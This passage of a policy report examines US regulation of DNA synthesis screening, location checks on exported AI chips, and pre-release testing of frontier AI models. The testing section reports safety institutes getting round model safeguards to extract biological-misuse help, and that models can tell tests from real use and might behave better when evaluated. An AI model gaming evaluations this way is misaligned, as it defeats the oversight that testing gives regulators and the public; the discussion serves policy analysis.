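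Mehta and Hopkins blame gridlock, in a period when Congress has passed fewer laws than ever, and disputes over which committee is in charge. They do not name an organised opponent. The path of the bills gives some support to their point about committees. A narrower bill on technical standards, H.R. 3029, went through the House Science Committee, while the mandate went to Energy and Commerce. The Science Committee also held a hearing on biosecurity in September 2026.

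Gridlock is a less satisfying explanation, because it does little more than restate that nothing passed. The House passed H.R. 3029 on 21 July 2026, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. That bill supports NIST's work on standards and does not oblige private suppliers to screen. The House could therefore act on the subject when a bill imposed little on anyone. A mandate requires committee leaders to settle who is in charge and give it scarce floor time, and few of them seem to have thought it urgent enough.

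The record since 2022 fits this reading. Mehta and Hopkins list 18 federal actions on screening since then, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and offer the increase as evidence of momentum. But the 18 are reports, letters, strategies, executive actions and bills. The only statute in their list is a 2022 California law on purchasing by the state's public universities. Members of Congress plainly knew about the problem but were not ready to give it priority.

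No known attack has used purchased DNA, so no disaster has created an opportunity to pass new rules. Sincere disagreement about the value of screening may also have slowed regulation. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that considers screening largely for show, because institutions already supervise the researchers who buy DNA. That argument is more convincing for universities than for the private buyers whom only a statute would reach.

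### Other countries

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have access to the same screening software, and none of them had a general mandate in force by late 2026 either. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary and resembles the American guidance of 2023. New Zealand's government included a mandate in its Gene Technology Bill, but the bill stalled because coalition partners disagreed about genetically modified organisms, not about screening.

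The European Commission has gone furthest. Its Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027, so Europe could have a general mandate before the United States does.

An American law would still affect suppliers abroad, because buyers in the United States make roughly 30% to 40% of the world's purchases and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. They attribute much of the gap, especially in poorer countries, to governments that have not yet considered the issue. In *Our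 work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, set a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

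## Checking where AI chips are, 2025 to 2026

The bills to make DNA screening compulsory have not left committee. In the same Congress, a bill to check where exported AI chips are was close to becoming law by the first week of December 2026, although the company it would affect most had resisted endorsing it.

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Developers use thousands of them together to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

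### How chips get past the controls

A typical smuggler sets up a shell company in a country that the controls do not cover, buys chips there and ships them on. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites press reports that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, and that a market vendor in Shenzhen was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that several routes into China were still open in September 2026, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

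BIS can approve or refuse an export, but it cannot reliably tell where the chip goes afterwards. Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled, and for years Nvidia disputed that smuggling was a problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

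### How to locate a chip with a stopwatch

Location verification means technical or physical checks that show roughly where an exported chip is. GPS is a poor tool for this because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

The leading alternative measures how long a message takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a short message, or "ping". The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

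d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Southern China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that fast cannot be in China. (Radio signals through air travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 km, which still rules out southern China.)

The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, so a fast reply shows that the chip is close. A slow reply does not show that it is far away, because cables take detours and busy networks add delays. A chip in the next street might take 30 milliseconds to answer.

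Servers also have to be near the chips they check, especially when the chips are close to a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could confirm that a chip was outside China only if the reply came within 1.4 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays could easily push replies past that limit, and many chips that really were in northern Vietnam would look suspicious.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, judged that locating a chip by ping is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls. The ping doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or expose the data it is processing.

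Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which machines keep checking that nearby machines are still there. This would show that a group had stayed together but not where it was, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

### What the Georgetown study found

In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which rates each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections did best. Pings were more robust than inventory software, video inspections, inspections by mail and other ways of locating a chip remotely. They cost less than sending inspectors and will scale better as the number of chips grows. But a ping can only raise a suspicion, so CSET would keep inspectors to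 follow up.

CSET concluded that location verification could be deployed at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The IAPS estimate sounds lower, at under $1 million to set up a scheme and maintain it for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is less than $10 each, a tiny fraction of the price of an AI chip. The two judgements may be compatible, because IAPS was pricing a software scheme, while CSET had in mind a system with its own servers, an outside operator and physical inspections.

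CSET expects the system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. CSET also warns that the available methods have significant shortcomings that limit their net value, and it thinks these shortcomings have received too little attention.

Some of the limits come from how pings work. A reply proves a chip's identity only if nobody else can imitate that chip, so the scheme depends on how well the hardware protects its secrets. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all, which could mean smuggling, a power cut or routine maintenance. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and pings will correctly place the chip in Malaysia.

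Pings have arguably reached the second of the three grades of feasibility, at least where the chips' owner cooperates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres. But export controls have to work against smugglers, and nobody has shown that pings would work against a well-funded one. Pings can still be useful without catching every smuggler, just as seismometers are useful without detecting every tiny nuclear test.

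CSET's advice on how to organise the checks matters as much as its choice of method. CSET would let companies try their own approaches first, then have BIS decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. A single body would keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, because otherwise each seller could blame the next. An outside organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The 2024 framework for DNA screening lacked such an independent check because it let suppliers vouch for themselves.

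### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, who also sponsored the DNA screening bill, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The act would require advanced AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

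The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require that covered chips sent abroad have a mechanism for reliably checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The bill as introduced had allowed 180 days. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, but a regulator might also have wanted more time to assess a new technology.

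The revised text lets Commerce require pings, but Commerce could instead accept on-site audits or statements from the companies. Rehman points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so a dishonest owner might know when to expect the inspectors and move the evidence in time.

The bill also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, the opposite of a technology-forcing law like the Clean Air Act of 1970. This wording protects companies from being ordered to do the impossible, but it also lets them dispute whether a technique qualifies, as carmakers disputed whether the catalytic converter was "available". Read literally, it could even exclude a technique that matures during the year Commerce has to write the rule.

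The Senate Banking Committee, chaired by Republican Tim Scott, has jurisdiction over export controls. In June 2026, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, and other members were still asking for a session to amend and vote on chip legislation, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

Supporters found another route in July, when lawmakers moved to add three chip export measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a measure included in it doesn't need its own floor time, which is scarce. The DNA screening bills had no similar bill to be included in.

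On 3 December 2026 Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. The best known of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case.

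As of 5 December the chip measures were not law. Leaders expected to release the text of the defence bill within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it. If the president signs it that month with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027, about 31 months after Cotton introduced his bill, to impose the requirement.

Scott made his announcement on the day Huang testified before his committee. In November, news had broken that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and was under American investigation for smuggling. Huang lost his job and got it back 11 days later, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

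The scandal seems to have opened a policy window and may have made it harder for the remaining holdouts to refuse, but it cannot explain everything, because the measures had been heading for the defence bill since July. The technology for locating a chip changed little between Warren's appeal in June and Scott's endorsement in December, which suggests that the main obstacle in those months was a lack of will among a few people who controlled the Senate's agenda.

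### "Potentially infeasible" or "of course we can do this"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this." The magazine published its report on 12 November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster acknowledged that the company "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement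 Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports.

Foster is campaigning for the bill, and his account of an unrecorded conversation would be weak evidence on its own. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced questions in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at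 "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, and described it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

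So by the end of 2026 it was hard to argue that nobody could build location checks. The trade association's wording also allows a more modest claim, that nobody had tested them against determined smugglers across the whole world market, which still seems true. Fleet Intelligence works for customers who want to show where their chips are, but a shell company that plans to resell its chips in Shenzhen doesn't want to do that. Nvidia's new requirement covers only one class of customer.

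The association's objection also applies more to some parts of the bill than to others. Data centre inspections are an established and tested practice, and the revised text would accept them. The dispute over whether pings are feasible therefore couldn't settle whether the whole bill was feasible, and lawmakers had to judge that when the industry had most of the technical knowledge.

### The case against tracking

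Opponents also have objections that do not depend on whether the technology works.

One objection is about security. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside an approved area. This answers most of the objection to the bill itself, though any software that responds to outside messages gives hackers one more thing to attack.

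Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under it, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A company might reasonably resist a mild measure, even a harmless one, because it expects a harsher one to follow.

Foreign customers might also dislike hardware that reports its location for the benefit of an American agency, and some might buy from another country if they had a good alternative. Nobody yet knows how many would, and companies that expect to lose sales have a reason to overstate the number. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for a defence bill without such additions in order to spare the chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

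Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the latest controls were time-consuming for customers who had already passed background checks, and that they risked "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. His reaction suggests that some honest buyers would accept tracking if it made licences easier to obtain, and that delay may burden them more than the software, which Nvidia provides free.

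Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. The essay concludes that tracking would need vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries, and that it is not feasible at scale. The point about intermediaries is sound, but location still gives a regulator important information, such as whether a chip has left Singapore for China, even if the regulator cannot tell who is using the chips that stayed.

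Commercial incentives help explain why chipmakers resisted a mandate while established DNA suppliers asked for one. A mandate would burden the DNA suppliers' cheaper rivals, but Nvidia had no comparable rival to hold back. Nvidia also receives the same price for a chip whether or not a later owner smuggles it. Its incentives changed once it faced hostile hearings and the threat of heavier regulation.

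### A faster rule for rented chips

While Congress negotiated, BIS acted on its own to regulate rented chips, announcing a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that an overseas data centre needs an American licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points BIS already uses to rate chips, the threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a model that went on sale in 2022. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Martin reports that the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

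| | Chip Security Act | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Congress | BIS |
| First made public | May 2025 | 16 November 2026 |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Awaiting votes in the defence bill | In force since 19 November |
| Time allowed for putting it into practice | One year for Commerce to impose the requirement | About three months for existing suppliers |
| What it addresses | Chips that leave their approved location | Chips that stay put but serve Chinese companies |

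The comparison makes BIS look slightly faster than it was, because officials must have worked on the rule before announcing it, and concern about rented chips was already years old. BIS also issued it as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and consider public comments afterwards. Even so, the executive branch could clearly move quickly once it wanted to.

BIS could probably also have done more about smuggling without waiting for Congress. In June 2025, CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that BIS could use its existing powers to make companies notify it whenever they exported, re-exported or sold a controlled chip (CNAS 2025). The resulting register would supply much of what CSET says location checks need, because a regulator has to know where a chip is supposed to be to tell whether it is in the wrong place.

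A rule that an agency can issue without Congress is also easier for a later administration to withdraw, as happened with the 2024 framework for DNA. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the remote-access rule a statutory basis. The Information, a technology news site cited by Faisal, reports that Nvidia also now makes neoclouds hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips. Those lists could help identify who is using a chip, which a ping cannot do.

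### Who would follow up the leads

BIS would have to run the new requirement alongside the new licences, and Transformer describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Pings reduce the number of routine inspections but produce leads that somebody has to investigate.

Suppose that pings covered a million exported chips, and that 1% failed to answer in time each month for innocent reasons. BIS would have 10,000 false alarms a month. If the silent chips were in large data centres, 500 to a site, BIS would need to make 20 visits a month, which five inspectors could handle at one visit a week each. If they were scattered in groups of ten, it would need 1,000 visits and 250 inspectors. These numbers are invented, but they show why the cost depends heavily on who owns the chips and how often checks raise false alarms.

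BIS could reduce the number of inspections by pinging a chip again before sending anyone, or by making the owner explain a missing reply. It would still need inspectors in the countries where smugglers operate, and permission from those governments to enter the buildings. The bill advanced despite a shortage of inspectors, but the shortage could well limit how many smuggled chips BIS finds.

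## Testing frontier AI models under United States law, 2024 to 2026

Location checks can show where a chip is but not what was trained on it, so finding out whether a model is dangerous requires testing the model itself. Many American proposals to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, involve testing before release. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess dangerous abilities, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

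### Who tests, and on what terms

Britain and the United States each announced a government testing institute in November 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, tests whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, break into computers, or escape human control. It also tries to get round developers' safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had succeeded with every system it tested, though the work was getting harder. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way of extracting help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

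In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before release. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model or stop a release if the test results are bad.

The American body has since changed its name twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help run the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

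A second federal programme began in June 2026, when President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model is first released to selected "trusted partners", though the developer can decline. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that this leaves no outsider in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the threshold, since they take no money from AI developers.

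The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to answer them, but that reason does not apply to the terms on which companies take part.

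Private evaluators also depend on the developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, but Anthropic could withdraw that access too.

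### What a test can establish

Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, the tester knows it has that ability. Failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the tester may have written a poor prompt or given the model too little time, and a more patient attacker might succeed.

Rare failures are hard to rule out for a simple arithmetical reason. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each occasion, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

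p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model never misbehaves in 10,000 trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than 3 times in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still misbehave up to 30,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which may not be true. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model could tell which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

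Car regulators faced this problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote that software, and investigators could eventually find it. An AI model might learn to behave better during tests than in use without anyone intending it, and researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internal workings well enough to rule that out.

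Testing gets harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A test provides little information once the best models pass nearly all of it, and harder tests cost more to calibrate. Suppose a tester pays three skilled people $100 an hour each to attempt 20 tasks, to measure how long the tasks take. If each task takes an hour, the bill is $6,000. If each takes a month of working time, or 160 hours, the bill is $960,000, and the models may have improved before the results are in.

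Governments and companies routinely test for particular dangerous abilities, so these tests have reached the second grade of feasibility. They fall short of the third because a model or its developer might well be able to fake a harmless result.

### A dispute over what to measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. His main measure was perplexity (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

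Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to 1/4, the loss falls to 1.39 and the perplexity to 4. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on how well models may predict text would set a minimum perplexity.

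Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, which companies rarely do, and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

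Pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for good results and learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss is also easy to game. A limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because they could keep improving their models that way without crossing the limit.

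Suppose a rule bars companies from pretraining a model below a perplexity of 4. One company stops pretraining at 4.1 and then spends ten times its usual budget on reinforcement learning. Another reaches 3.9 and does hardly any reinforcement learning. Only the first company complies, although its model may be far more dangerous. The European threshold for training computation has a similar weakness.

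Both companies have a stake in the answer, because each would presumably prefer a measure that does not make it stop first. Still, Kaplan's main objection follows from how the measure works, regardless of who raises the objection, and Pachocki had himself proposed using other measurements alongside loss. A rough measure may be good enough for a company that wants to pace itself, but a regulator that intends to impose fines needs a test as objective as the one the Sixth Circuit required for airbags.

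### What California kept and what it dropped

California's legislature had tried to write such a rule in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained several amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

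Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

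Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So Newsom was willing to sign a law aimed at the largest developers after all. He could fairly argue that a badly placed threshold does less harm when developers only have to publish something. But the two measures differed mainly in what they required.

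The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
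| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Report a serious incident within | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for a repeat |

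SB 53 kept disclosure duties from SB 1047 but dropped the duties to withhold a model or allow outside audits. It also lowered the fines. For a model whose computation cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. California's attorney general can still sue a company under SB 53 for breaking its own published safety plan, which makes voluntary promises legally binding, though a company can respond by promising less.

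### Washington against the states

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to get preemption into that year's defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to block those laws.

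By 2026 supporters of preemption were offering federal measures in exchange for overriding state laws. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that offered more in return. It would also override state laws, but it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

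Companies reasonably object to following fifty different state laws. Their objection was weaker in 2025 because many of those calling for a national standard were willing to go without one.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI called for slower AI development, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten human survival. AI agents had also recently hacked into public websites. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited those incidents in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

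House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected calls for government action. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass.

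| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, and preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
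| Thune and Klobuchar | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |

The bills depend on very different levels of scientific capability. Obernolte and Trahan's needs little more than SB 53 does, while Hawley and Blumenthal's needs a competent federal laboratory. The version Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is stricter than their talk of adding "process" suggests, because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part in the testing. A kill switch is fairly simple for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but it would not reach stolen or downloaded copies. Sanders and Casar would need a legal definition of superintelligence and a way to tell when a company was approaching it, which the argument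 over perplexity shows is still far off.

In mid-September, Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had not released the text of their proposal, and Thune was unsure whether it would gain support, even though he might have seemed the sponsor most likely to get a vote. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote and cited a tight timetable and other priorities. Senator John Kennedy tried a smaller measure, a kill switch under the companies' own control, because he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). The House then left for six weeks.

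### Money, opinion and the midterm elections

AI companies and investors had spent heavily to influence the elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates), raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put about $65 million into its own committees. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

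Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, reports that pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars and got almost nothing for it. It is unclear whether Musk alone spent that sum, and he had many aims besides AI policy. Brockman's donations seem inconsistent with the limits he proposed in November, although a person can want federal limits and still oppose state laws.

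Polls have shown public support for AI regulation for some time. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. In a Pew survey published that April, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Respondents give up nothing by expressing support, and these polls don't show whether anyone would change their vote over the issue.

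On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI does not seem to have decided many votes outside those local contests, but still thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Newton reports that Hashim expects a law on frontier models in early 2027, perhaps signed by Trump.

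That signature matters because Democrats probably could not override a veto alone. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto with everyone voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 and 29 Republicans. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, sees another danger in both parties' history of giving way to the technology industry's money and its warnings about the economy and national security. The new members take their seats in January, when sponsors will have to reintroduce the current bills.

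### The case for restraint

Opponents of regulation have better arguments than "hoax".

Opponents of regulation most often cite competition with China. American rules do not bind Chinese developers, and if the United States loses its lead, it also loses much of its influence over how anyone builds AI. This argument is strong against a pause by one country but fairly weak against testing. If the lead is six months, a 30-day test before each release would cut it to about five months and no further, because developers can work on the next model while they wait. A ban on training beyond some limit would use up the whole lead in six months if China did not stop too.

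The benefits of a rule are also uncertain, and a bad test can do harm, as the crash test for early airbags did. Developers who must pass a fixed AI test may train models to do well on it, and officials may then trust models they should not. Delay also harms people who would benefit from models that help fix security flaws or speed up medical research.

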